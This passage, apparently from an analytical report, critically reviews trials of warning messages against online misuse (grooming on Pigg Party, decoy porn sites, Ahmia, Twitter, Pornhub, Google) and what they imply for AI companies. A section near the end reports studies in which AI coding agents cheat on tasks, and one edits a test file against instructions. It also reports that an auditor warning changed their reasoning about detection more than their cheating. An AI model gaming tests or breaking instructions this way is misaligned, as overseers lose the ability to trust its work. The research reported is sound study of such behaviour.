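It is less certain that a single message worked for twelve weeks. A quarter of the warned women received at least one more message, so part of the effect in the third month may come from reminders. The later periods also extend beyond the end of the trial on 30 June. Even a player the system listed on the first day did not reach day 141 until July, so every violation in the last row of the table happened after the trial ended. Takano and colleagues do not report whether CyberAgent then started warning the control group. If it did, those warnings could have narrowed the gap between the groups even if nobody had forgotten the original message.

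### Regression to the mean

Violations fell steeply in both groups after the day of listing. If CyberAgent had warned everybody, it could easily have attributed the whole decline to the warning.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 players commit a violation around the time the system flags them, and that 40 of every 1,000 warned players do so a month later. A company that had warned every flagged player would report a 60% reduction. But if 50 of every 1,000 unwarned players also commit a violation a month later, most of the decline would have happened anyway, and the warning reduced violations by only 20%. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches Pigg Party's.

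The main reason for such a decline is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. The Pigg Party model scored players on two weeks of behaviour, so a score reflects both lasting habits and whatever happened in that time, such as a new contact or a school holiday. The highest-ranked players tend to have risky habits and also to have had an unusually risky fortnight. Their next fortnight is usually less risky, even if their habits haven't changed.

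A strict threshold makes this worse, because more extreme scores are usually due in larger part to temporary circumstances. An AI company that warns only its highest-risk users should therefore expect a large decline in their misuse even if the warnings have no effect.

The system chose players who had recently been active, and some of them were bound to lose interest and leave. CyberAgent may also have penalised some offenders after listing them. Both factors would affect the two groups alike.

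### How many of the findings could be luck?

The main results consist of 42 tests, covering violations and the two kinds of victimisation, separately for women and men, in each of seven periods. Nine of these tests were significant, compared with about two expected by chance if the warning had no effect.

A Bonferroni correction guards against chance findings by dividing the usual significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.05/42, or about 0.0012. Only the reduction in women's violations in the first two weeks (p = 0.0003) meets this threshold. The correction is too strict for tests that overlap, and these overlap a good deal because the same women appear in every period and a single conversation can produce both a violator and a victim. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which allows about 5% of the results it accepts to be false on average,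 adds only the reduction in women's victimisation in avatar chat during the first two weeks.

All 21 estimates for women favour the warning, which gives some further support for an effect on women. For men, 10 of the 21 do, as would be expected if the warning had no effect on them. Because the tests overlap, the women's results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Still, it seems more likely that the warning reduced women's violations for some weeks than that its effect stopped abruptly on day 15. The trial was too small to show exactly how many weeks the effect lasted.

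Takano and colleagues list five hypotheses, none of which mentions gender, yet they report effects on violations and victimisation only for women and men separately. They may have planned this split from the start, but they do not mention a published plan. Takano works for CyberAgent, which also funded Toriumi, so a repeat of the trial by researchers with no ties to the company would be valuable.

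### Did women respond more than men?

A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men do not prove that the warning affected them differently. There were fewer men, so a similar effect might have narrowly missed significance among them.

It is possible to test the difference by working backwards from the published figures. If *e* is the proportional reduction in violations, let *L* = ln(1 − *e*). Dividing the size of *L* by the *z* value that corresponds to the p-value gives its approximate standard error, a measure of how much *L* would vary by chance. For days 1–14:

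- Women: *L* = ln(0.784) = −0.243 and *z* = 3.62, so the standard error is 0.067.
- Men: *L* = ln(0.892) = −0.115 and *z* = 1.69, so the standard error is 0.068.

The gap between women and men is 0.128, with a standard error of √(0.067² + 0.068²), or about 0.095. If women and men responded equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for men runs from a reduction of 22% to an increase of 2%, so the effect on men may be as large as the central estimate for women.

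The evidence for a difference between women and men is stronger in days 15–28 (p ≈ 0.01). But this is the strongest result from seven periods, and it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. Women's estimated reduction is larger than men's in every period, so a real difference is plausible but not established.

A company that warns everybody will also want to know the average effect. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, suggests that the warning reduced violations by about 16% in the first two weeks (p ≈ 0.0002) and by about 3%, 6% and 8% in the next three periods. The early effect therefore holds in the combined estimate, but the claim that it lasted twelve weeks rests largely on the results for women.

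The labels "women" and "men" are approximate, because the researchers did not know players' genders and used those of their avatars. In an earlier survey of Pigg Party players, 93.5% of female players used female avatars and 87.1% of male players used male ones. If those figures hold for a population that is 61% female, about 8% of female avatars belong to men and about 10% of male avatars belong to women. Men's share of female avatars could be higher among flagged players, because a man who wants to gain a girl's trust has a reason to pose as a girl. *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, a qualitative study, identifies secrecy about online identity as one of the themes in this kind of offending. This mixing does not undermine the comparison between warned and unwarned players with female avatars, but it would tend to hide part of any real difference between women and men.

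### Players who affect one another

A randomised trial is easiest to interpret when warning one person does not affect anyone else, but on Pigg Party warned and unwarned players met in the same rooms. If a warned girl left a room and the man she was avoiding approached an unwarned girl instead, this would count as a success in the trial, even though the warning had only moved the harm to the unwarned group. Other effects would make the warning look less effective than it was. A warned girl might pass the advice on to an unwarned friend, and a warned man who stopped approaching girls would leave girls in both groups alone.

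These effects are probably modest. An earlier study cited in the preprint counted at least 550,000 active players in half a year, so the company warned only about 2% of players. Most of the people the warned players met would have been in neither flagged group. The problem would be more serious if risky players mainly met one another. A chatbot trial would largely avoid this problem because chatbot users seldom meet on the service.

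The fixed length of the lists may also have caused a small bias. If the warning led some players to behave more safely, they would have dropped down the ranking, and safer players would have replaced them on later lists. The players on the warned group's lists would then have been slightly safer than those on the control group's, making later warnings appear more effective than they were. Takano and colleagues could check this by analysing only the players listed in the first nine days, before anyone could appear a second time.

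### Second and third messages

About 25% of the women and 38% of the men in the warned group received more than one message, and 4% of the women and 7% of the men received five or more. Takano and colleagues conclude that repetition weakened the effect, but their figures don't show this clearly.

In the first two weeks after a second message, women committed 31.6% fewer violations than women in the control group who had been flagged twice. In the next two weeks they committed 36.7% fewer. Both reductions are larger than those for flagged women as a whole. In days 29–56 the warned women committed 9.1% more violations than the control group, but this difference was not significant. After a third message, women committed more violations than the control group in all three periods, though again not significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the first two weeks after the third message runs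 from about a third fewer violations to nearly twice as many, so that message could have increased violations, had no effect or worked as well as the first. Men showed no significant effect after two or three messages.

The paper reports that repeated messages had no significant effect on victimisation, but in one of its tables, women who received two messages were 12.9% less likely to be victims in avatar chat in days 15–28 (p = 0.015). This result deserves little weight, because the tables on repeated messages contain 36 tests, of which three are significant, and chance alone would produce about two. None of the three passes a Bonferroni correction.

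These comparisons are imprecise, and they also lose some of the protection of random assignment. Whether the system lists a player again depends on what the player does after the first listing, which the first message may have changed. If the message persuaded the more cautious women to change their behaviour, for example, fewer of them would appear on a second list, and the warned women who did appear would be unusually stubborn. More of the cautious women in the control group, who received no message, would remain on the list. The second message would then look less effective than it is. Similar proportions of women appeared only once in the two groups (75.0% and 74.7%), so this selection was probably slight, but the women who reappeared could still have differed between the groups. To measure the effect of a second message properly, researchers would have to randomly choose which previously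 warned players receive one.

### Did targets change, or offenders?

Takano and colleagues use routine activity theory to interpret their results. They think that women, who are more often targets, heeded the message and avoided risky situations. Men, who are more often offenders, did not change their behaviour. On this view, the message made targets less available, but the impression that a guardian was watching did not deter offenders.

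Takano and colleagues' main evidence is night use. Over the 84 days after listing, the median woman in the warned group chatted or sent direct messages in about 9 separate night-time hours, compared with 10 in the control group. This difference was significant (p = 0.0005). The difference for men was not, although the median was also one hour lower in the warned group (14 compared with 15). Among women who were online more at night, and so had more opportunity to get into trouble, night use was only about 4% lower in the warned group. This is too small to explain a fall of 11% to 22% in violations, unless the missing hours were by far the riskiest. The paper also gives no figures for daytime use, so warned women may have been chatting slightly less at all hours.

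The authors also contrast a lasting effect in avatar chat with a brief one in direct messages, but the data do not show this difference. In six of the seven periods, the estimated reduction in women's victimisation was larger in direct messages than in avatar chat. Most of the estimates for direct messages were not significant because they were much less precise. The authors suggest that a player can easily leave a room but finds it harder to break off contact with a friend, which is plausible but not shown by the data.

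The explanation relies on gender, which is a poor guide to who is a predator, since most flagged men had no recorded violation and some were probably potential victims. A more direct test would measure the message's effect separately on the users the system listed as likely violators and those it listed as likely victims. Takano and colleagues do not report these effects, which would be informative even though the lists did not separate predators from victims perfectly.

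If the authors are right that offenders did not respond to the warnings, the trial offers little encouragement to AI companies, because a chatbot conversation usually includes no human target who could read a warning and leave, only the potential offender. The men's results are the closest the trial comes to direct evidence about offenders. They are compatible with a modest reduction for two weeks and show no sign of one after that.

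The trial is more encouraging for chatbots if many of the women were careless violators who gave out a phone number or agreed to meet somebody. Some chatbot users are careless too, such as those who do not know that OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing. A reminder of the rules might work on them, as it seems to have worked on women on Pigg Party. It would reduce recorded violations, perhaps by a lot, but have little effect on fraudsters and others who cause the most harm.

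Takano and colleagues suggest that a different message might influence men. In Japan, luring a minor is a crime even if the minor consents and no sexual contact takes place, and they believe many people do not know this. A message explaining the law would address offenders directly, which the 2022 message did not do. The trial therefore does not show whether offenders would be deterred by a warning that names what they did and threatens to close their account.

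## Other randomised experiments with warnings

The Pigg Party message read like safety advice and contained no threats. Other researchers have randomly assigned blunter messages, including threats of arrest and suspension, and most found that the warnings reduced at least some of the conduct they addressed. The effects were largest in experiments that measured a single click moments after the message appeared, and smaller in experiments that followed people's later conduct.

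### Decoy websites

A decoy website, or honeypot, looks genuine but exists so that researchers can observe what visitors do. The Australian legal scholar Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues built one called GetFit, a working fitness site for men, and added fake adverts for pornography. They attracted visitors by advertising to young Australian men on social media. A man who clicked a fake advert went either straight to the entrance page of a pornography site or first to a full-screen warning. The researchers measured whether he pressed the entrance page's "enter" button, which led only to a maintenance notice.

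*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment. The researchers advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children, and randomly assigned 419 visitors to see one of four warnings or no warning. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives the wording. Two messages described harm. One said that the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children, and the other said that the women shown might suffer lasting distress. A third message said that police might obtain IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to track users. The fourth said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. Of the men who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 48% of those who saw the arrest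 message and about half of those who saw the tracking message. The harm messages had smaller effects.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) then tested a warning about uploading pictures. Between August 2019 and March 2020, the researchers ran adverts offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 visitors who clicked were probably mostly men aged 18 to 32. The warning, which named Australia's online safety regulator as its source, said that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. One version added a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and being arrested.

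| | No warning | Text | Text and animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked the advert | 102 | 177 | 249 |
| Reached the entrance page | 96 | 98 | 117 |
| Pressed "enter" | 61 (60%) | 76 (43%) | 94 (38%) |

The odds of turning back (the probability of turning back divided by the probability of not doing so) were 1.98 times as high with the text warning as with none (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.24), and 2.45 times as high with the animation (1.53 to 3.93). These figures are odds ratios, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same in both groups. The difference between the text and the animation could easily be due to chance.

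The whole effect occurred at the warning screen. Nearly half of the men who saw the text version left at that point. Those who continued were more likely to press "enter" than the unwarned men who reached the same page (78% against 64%), presumably because the less determined had already left. But part of the effect may come from the interruption, since any full-screen message that requires a click will lose some visitors. A stricter test would have shown the control group an unrelated message of the same size.

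All four warnings in the first experiment interrupted visitors in the same way, so their results offer some evidence on whether a warning's content matters. The most effective warning turned back 52% of visitors and the least effective 38%, which suggests that it does. However, two equally effective warnings would differ by that much by chance about 7% of the time, and a chance gap of that size is more likely between the best and worst of four.

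The group sizes in the second experiment are harder to explain. Prichard and colleagues attribute the imbalance to their random-number generator, which does not guarantee equal groups. But if each visitor had an equal chance of joining each group, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in a trillion experiments. The software may have given the groups unequal chances, which would be harmless. Or the researchers may have lost records after assignment, perhaps when they removed repeated IP addresses and automated visitors. That could bias the result if they lost more records of one kind of visitor from one group than from another.

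*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a threat with messages that encouraged users to seek help. Of the men who saw a warning, 35% to 47% tried to enter the "barely legal" site. The published odds ratios imply that 73 of the 100 unwarned men did so, the same number as in the first experiment. The two experiments may therefore share a control group, in which case their results are not independent.

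None of the three experiments recorded what the men did next. Those who turned back could have opened another pornography site. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Effective", but the evidence is about whether people enter one website. The men were also probably easier to discourage than committed offenders, because they had come for fitness articles and clicked an advert. The chatbot equivalent would be to show a warning as soon as a user submits a forbidden request and measure whether the user withdraws it.

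### Banners for computer intruders

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for intruders to break into and randomly chose which ones would display a warning banner after a successful break-in. The banner said that the system was monitored and that unauthorised use was forbidden and could lead to prosecution. The first of two experiments recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers.

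The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which means that offenders limit their offending to reduce the risk instead of stopping. The banner had less effect on the length of repeat intrusions on computers with a fast connection, which are more useful to an intruder. This fits the earlier prediction that warnings work less well on people with more to gain.

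A chatbot warning might have a similar effect. If users asked three forbidden questions in a session instead of ten, a study that counted only how many users misused the service would show no change. The harm would depend on what users obtained in these shorter sessions. A chatbot user may need only one good answer, just as an intruder can copy a password file in seconds.

### The Ahmia experiment

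Ahmia is a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that conceals its users' identities and hosts a large amount of child sexual abuse material. Ahmia filters out sites with this material and blocks searches containing any of 1,281 banned terms. Anyone who makes a blocked search sees a warning with a link to ReDirection, a free and anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of the warning matters.

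The study covered 140 days in 2025 and 19.6 million searches, of which 3.1 million triggered a warning. Some people who triggered a warning were probably not looking for images of children, because the banned terms include general sexual words such as "porn". Ahmia bans these words because searches for them on its service are strongly associated with seeking abuse material.

For the first 70 days, Ahmia kept its existing warning. For the next 70, from 1 September to 9 November, it used nine new messages. One was neutral and simply described the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each in a negative and a positive version, summarised here:

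| Theme | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Law | You risk arrest and could lose your relationships, job or freedom | Professional help may reduce that risk |
| Harm | Searching for and viewing these images adds to the harm to children | Getting help is one way to stop the harm |
| Control | Do not dwell on what stops you from getting help | Getting anonymous help is easier than you think |
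| Distress | Searching is likely to cause you shame, guilt and anxiety | Getting help can relieve those feelings |

On most days, Ahmia showed everyone the same message, following a fixed rotation. Every tenth day, it picked messages at random. These seven randomised days produced 162,873 warnings and provide the best evidence, because Ahmia showed the different messages on the same days and to the same kinds of users.

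On the randomised days, 12.2% of neutral warnings led to a click on a help link. All eight active messages had higher click rates, of about 13% to 20% (odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76). The negative harm message had the highest rate, followed by the positive harm message, then the messages about law and control. The distress messages had the lowest rates of the eight. The order was similar across the whole campaign, with odds ratios from 1.11 to 1.60.

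The published confidence intervals for the randomised days are probably too narrow. Ahmia does not track users, so the researchers could not tell whether ten warnings went to ten people or to one person searching ten times, and they analysed each warning as a separate case. This matters little for the overall finding that active messages attracted more clicks, but it makes the order of messages with similar results less certain.

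Ó Ciardha and colleagues also ran an interrupted time-series analysis, which compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a change. The click rate rose from 8.7% before the campaign to 15.7% during it. The odds of a click doubled when the campaign launched (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.31), and the increase did not clearly fade over the following 70 days.

The new wording does not explain the whole increase in clicks. At the launch, Ahmia also replaced a stack of separate panels with a simpler page that made the link to ReDirection more prominent. Even the neutral message, at 12.2%, attracted many more clicks than the old warning. Judging by that figure, about half of the overall increase may be due to the new page rather than to persuasive wording.

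The campaign had no detectable effect on forbidden searches. In the study's totals, blocked searches made up 15.83% of all searches before the campaign and 15.84% during it. In the time-series model, the odds ratio at the launch was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.13, which is compatible with a moderate fall or a small rise. No message differed clearly from the neutral one, with odds ratios from 0.94 to 1.05.

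Everyone who made a blocked search saw some warning, both before and during the campaign. The study therefore compares warnings with one another rather than with no warning, and its result does not mean that warnings fail to deter people. Ahmia's earlier measures may also have already put off the people who were easiest to deter, since forbidden searches had been falling for years.

The daily rotation also made any effect on searches hard to detect. A message appears only after a forbidden search, so it can prevent only later searches. If Monday's message persuaded someone not to search on Tuesday, the missing search would count in favour of Tuesday's message. Detecting such an effect would require following individual users. Ahmia's privacy rules prevent this, but a chatbot company could do it.

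### Seeking help and stopping

In the Ahmia data, a click on the link to the self-help programme ReDirection counts as a success, whether or not the person gives up forbidden searches. Someone who opened the programme out of curiosity, closed it and searched again in different words would therefore count as a success, while someone so alarmed by the warning that they left Tor for good without clicking would count as a failure.

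A message could therefore frighten many people away and still have a low click rate, or have a high click rate without reducing offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 trial of online therapy as evidence that established programmes can reduce risk, so persuading more people to seek help is worthwhile in itself. But working out how much abuse the messages prevented would also require knowing how many of the people who clicked started the programme, and how many of those stopped searching.

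The same problem would arise if an AI company added a helpline link to its warnings. The company could easily count clicks, and better wording would probably increase them. It could learn from the clicks whether users wanted help, but not whether misuse had fallen. For many kinds of misuse, such as fraud, few users are likely to want help.

### Threats against anonymous users

The message that police could trace IP addresses was one of the most effective on GetFit. It would be far less believable on Tor, which is designed to make tracing infeasible. Users who trust Tor to hide them have little reason to think they are more likely to be caught, however severe the penalty.

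Ó Ciardha and colleagues therefore did not threaten to trace anyone, though their negative legal message mentioned the risk of arrest. A legal message can still interrupt a search and remind the user that the conduct is a crime. It can also make help more appealing to someone who already fears arrest, which may be why the legal messages got more clicks than the neutral one.

Users can dismiss a threat even when they could be identified. Prichard and colleagues describe a 2011 study of a warning that police might be called, which teenagers rated as less effective than adults did. One suggested explanation is that the teenagers knew more about technology and so were less inclined to believe the warning. A chatbot company's threat to close an account is more believable, but it still does little to deter users who can easily open another.

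### Police visits to repeat offenders

In Sacramento, California, police officers gave a much stronger warning in person. Ariel, Englefield and Denley (2019), in *I heard it through the grapevine*, used police records to identify people with at least three arrests in the previous four years, including at least one in the past two years and at least one for an offence in the FBI's main category of crimes, which ranges from theft to murder. Each person was also linked to at least three other offenders through joint arrests.

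The researchers randomly assigned half of these prolific offenders to a meeting with an officer. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, the officer told them, aloud and in a pamphlet, that the police were now watching them more closely. The officer also gave them a list of services that might help them stay out of trouble. The researchers then used police records to compare this group's offending with the control group's.

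Offending fell by 21.3% among the people who received a visit. It also fell by 11.0% among their criminal associates, whom the officers had not approached, and by 15.0% across their whole networks. Ariel and colleagues conclude that the message spread from the offenders who heard it to the people they committed crimes with.

The officers approached people because of their records, without evidence tying them to a current case, so the visits resemble a warning based on predicted misuse. Ariel and colleagues consider this approach promising, but say that threats following a specific detected crime can have perverse effects on some offenders. Their trial did not compare the two approaches, so it cannot show that a company should warn users before a violation rather than after one.

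The offer of help may have contributed to the result, but the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the threat because the same visit included both.

Police records are also an imperfect measure of crime. If officers did watch the warned offenders more closely, they would have caught a larger share of their crimes, and the true reduction would be larger than 21.3%. It would be smaller if the offenders just took more care to avoid being seen.

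In a chatbot trial, the control group could hear about the warnings, as could have happened on Pigg Party. Chatbot users do not see one another's warnings, but organised fraudsters talk to one another, as do people who share ways around a model's refusals.

### Suspension warnings on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested a threat of suspension that AI companies could easily copy. They found about 4,300 Twitter users who had recently used hateful language and who followed an account that Twitter had suspended. They reasoned that these "suspension candidates" would believe a warning because Twitter had already suspended someone they followed. They randomly assigned each user to receive one of several warnings or none.

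The researchers sent the warnings from six Twitter accounts set up for the purpose. These accounts tagged the users in public, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. Different versions of the warning emphasised the legitimacy of the sender, the credibility of the threat or the consequences of losing an account.

The warnings reduced the proportion of users' tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10% in the following week. A more polite version, which acknowledged that "you have every right to express yourself" before warning that hate speech could lead to suspension, reduced it by 15% to 20%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The effect had disappeared a month later.

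The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they are less likely to have picked a favourable result afterwards. The advantage of the polite version is less certain than the overall effect because each version went to only some of the users. Yildirim and colleagues say only that messages designed to seem legitimate "seem to be the most effective".

A chatbot company can suspend users, which the researchers could not do, so its threat should be more credible. But the Twitter warnings were public, and some users may have changed their behaviour out of embarrassment because other people could see the accusation. A chatbot warning is private, so it would lose that effect, though it would also give users less reason to make a show of defiance.

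A much larger trial suggests that an effect can last longer when the messages continue. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* describes a 20-week campaign on X (formerly Twitter) in Nigeria. The researchers selected 73,136 users who had previously engaged with hate speech and randomly assigned them to receive videos in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged tolerance. Hateful content fell by 2.5% to 5.5% during the campaign, and about three-quarters of that reduction persisted over the next four months. The videos appealed to users' values and did not warn them of punishment, so the trial cannot show that repeated threats would have lasting effects. It does show that repeated messages to people chosen for their past conduct can work for longer than a month.

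### How the experiments compare

The experiments answer different questions, depending on whom they warned and how long they watched.

| Experiment | Did the researchers choose people by risk? | Comparison | Did they follow the same people afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy websites | No; they warned men who clicked an advert | No warning | No; they recorded one decision |
| Intruder banners | No; they warned anyone who broke in | No banner | No; they recorded intrusions on each computer |
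| Ahmia | No; the site warned anyone who used a banned term | Neutral message | No; they had only search totals |
| Sacramento | Yes, by arrest record | No visit | Yes, in police records |
| Twitter | Yes, by hateful tweets and a suspended contact | No warning | Yes, for about a month |
| Pigg Party | Yes, by risk score | No warning | Yes, for up to 24 weeks |

Of these trials, only the Pigg Party one used a model's prediction about people who had no recorded penalty. In the Sacramento and Twitter trials, people were chosen for what they had already done, which is closer to how AI companies describe their warnings.

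On the decoy websites, the most effective messages cut attempts to enter by a third to a half. The Sacramento visits reduced offending by about a fifth, and the Twitter warnings reduced hateful tweets by a tenth to a fifth for a short time. The Pigg Party estimate for women and men combined, about 16% over two weeks, is in the same range. The comparison is rough because these figures measure different things, but there are good reasons to expect a warning to have its greatest effect at the moment of decision, when the user has just read it and can comply by pressing a button. Over the next month, the same person will make many more decisions without the message in view.

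A chatbot company could show a warning as soon as a user makes a forbidden request, or send one to users whose conduct over several weeks looks risky. The decoy experiments suggest that an immediate warning would persuade many users to withdraw the request, but only the trials that followed people over time offer any guidance on whether those users would still be obeying the rules a month later.

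### Which wording works best?

No single message worked best across these experiments. Threats about police and the law worked better than descriptions of harm on GetFit, but descriptions of harm attracted more clicks than legal warnings on Ahmia. These results are compatible because the GetFit result is about users turning back and the Ahmia result is about users seeking help.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants ranked possible warnings for ordinary search engines. Participants thought that legal messages would best deter people, and that messages about accessible help and personal benefits would best persuade them to seek help. These rankings do not match the results on Ahmia, where the harm messages attracted the most clicks and the distress messages the fewest of the eight. A company could therefore choose badly if it picked its wording by asking users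 which message they found most persuasive.

Warnings could work without threats. In the 2024 decoy experiment, a message encouraging users to seek help worked almost as well as a threat with an image. About 40% of the men who saw the help message tried to enter the site, compared with 35% of those who saw the threat, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The polite Twitter message also did well, although it still mentioned suspension. This is encouraging for companies that expect many false positives and don't want to accuse innocent users.

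Neither the animation nor the images clearly improved the decoy warnings, perhaps because a message that fills the screen already has the reader's attention. Positive and negative framing differed only modestly in their effects on Ahmia. The effect of Ahmia's new page suggests that the placement of the message may matter more. A company might therefore gain more from moving a warning out of an email and into the conversation than from rewording it, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

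### Telling AI agents that a human is watching

Two experiments from late 2026 tested similar messages on AI agents instead of people. Their results apply at most to accounts operated by agents, such as when a customer connects a model to software that sends requests unsupervised. On these accounts, a warning in the conversation may never reach the person responsible for the agent.

In the coding experiment by Ozer and Nti described earlier, the odds of cheating were an estimated 40% lower on average with the message about a human auditor, but this difference was not significant after correction. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of attempts without the message and 75% with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed. Two Claude models never cheated in either condition. The researchers later added two more models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60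 attempts without the message and 26 of 60 with it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time.

The message affected the agents' written reasoning more consistently than their behaviour. Among attempts that involved cheating, the share in which the reasoning discussed detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. Neither model cheated noticeably less. One Qwen agent edited a test file against instructions after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the change was necessary.

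The second experiment produced the opposite of what routine activity theory predicts. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams with a shared chat and forbade them to discuss their tasks there. They told half of the teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. In those teams, 6.3% of agents posted about their own task, compared with 3.2% in the other teams. That is only about 40 agents compared with 20, but the difference is larger than chance would readily explain.

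Most of the forbidden posts were reports that a test contradicted the instructions, and several were addressed to the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that mentioning an auditor made the chat look like an official place to report problems. If so, the message increased rule-breaking by encouraging openness that many operators would welcome. The monitored teams cheated slightly less often on the coding tasks, although the researchers had not planned to test this.

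Warnings to agent-run accounts could therefore have very different effects depending on which model the customer uses, and the effects might change with a new version of the same model. If the provider also sent the warning to the account holder, it would at least reach someone who can change the agent's instructions or turn it off.

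## Before-and-after studies and surveys

Large services usually introduce a warning for everyone at once, which leaves no control group. Researchers can only compare conduct before and after the change, or between places with and without it. These studies cover far more people than the randomised experiments, and most found that forbidden conduct fell after a warning. However, some users may have been about to stop anyway. Others may have returned after the study ended, moved to another service, or given up because the service had also blocked what they wanted.

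### Would users have stopped anyway?

The pornography site Pornhub bans searches for terms associated with sexual images of children. Since February 2021, people in the UK who try such a search have seen a warning that the material is illegal. The warning refers them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity. In March 2022, Pornhub added reThink, a chatbot with pre-written replies that appears with the warning and offers the same help.

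*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. It had records of about 2.18 million such sessions between May 2022 and April 2023. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the result as 82% of 2.8 million users, but the evaluation counted sessions, not users, and 2.8 million is the number of times the chatbot appeared.

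Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning existed, so the 82% figure does not measure how many people the warning deterred. If 80% of these sessions would have included only one forbidden search without the warning, it changed the outcome in just 2% of them, whereas if only 40% would have, it changed the outcome in 42%.

Many users probably would have stopped anyway. Aylo's list has tens of thousands of terms, some ambiguous, and one user told the chatbot that the search was an accident. *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) describes a married father, called Alex, who said he had been looking only for legal pornography about sexual domination. He suspected that the phrase "against her will" had triggered the warning. He rang the helpline because he feared prosecution, and rang again days later because anxiety was affecting his sleep and appetite. If his account is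 true, he was a false positive, and his case shows that a warning can distress such users even if they keep their access.

The published counts also make it possible to calculate how often a session continued after each warning:

| Warnings so far in the session | Sessions that reached this number | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
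| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |

The rising percentages could mean that users got used to the warnings or that the less determined users dropped out first. Longer sessions also gave people more chances to trigger a warning. Sessions with one warning averaged 25 searches, while those with three averaged 56.

Scanlan and colleagues found that in sessions with a single warning, the warning tended to come early, and suggest that users may have given up after it. But in 37% of all warned sessions, the user's first action was a forbidden search, so many single warnings would come early even if they had no effect. Also, a session with only one warning cannot, by definition, include a later forbidden search.

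Better evidence comes from July 2023, when the partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks but kept the written warning. That month, 0.0875% of searches triggered a warning, a rate about 9% higher than the 0.0803% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running. This suggests that the chatbot deterred some searches. But the rate had been 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, and about two-thirds of the fall between July 2021 and July 2022 remained when the chatbot was off. Either the chatbot's effect continued after it was switched off, or most of the fall had another cause.

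One possible cause is a change to Aylo's list of banned terms, which the company constantly updates. Removing a common but harmless term would reduce the number of warnings, and adding one would increase it, even if users behaved the same way. The wording of the warning also changed in May and June 2023, just before the chatbot went offline. Scanlan and colleagues caution that the period without the chatbot was short.

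Few people sought help through the chatbot. It appeared 2.8 million times, leading to 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now and 490 visits to the helpline's website. Some people who rang the helpline after seeing a warning wanted to change their behaviour, but others wanted staff to remove the warning so they could carry on.

### Comparing countries

Google has shown warnings on searches for child sexual abuse material since 2013. Until February 2025, the message in most countries focused on how to report such material. Google then introduced a version that stresses the consequences of looking for it and puts anonymous help first. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how often people searched for the material again in the same session. The team included Google staff and outside experts.

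The researchers compared nine countries that received the new message, including the United States, Germany and Australia, with five that had no warning before or after the change: Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received the new message. Suppose the share of sessions with a repeat search fell from 40% to 35% where Google changed the message, and from 40% to 39% in the comparison countries. The estimated effect would be a fall of four percentage points, because one of the five points would probably have occurred anyway.

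Umbach and colleagues estimate that the new message reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). The reduction was 5.6 points when they compared only European countries. If 20% of sessions had a repeat search under the old message, a 3.8-point drop would cut that share by nearly a fifth, but if 60% did, it would cut it by only about a sixteenth. The estimate covers only the switch from one warning to another, so the effect of having a warning, compared with none, could be larger.

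This design accounts for users who would have stopped anyway, as long as the two groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Umbach and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends before the launch, but they had only about three weeks of earlier data. They also tried comparing languages within the same countries, such as English with Spanish in the United States, where only English-language users received the new message. They abandoned this comparison because the language groups were already on different trends.

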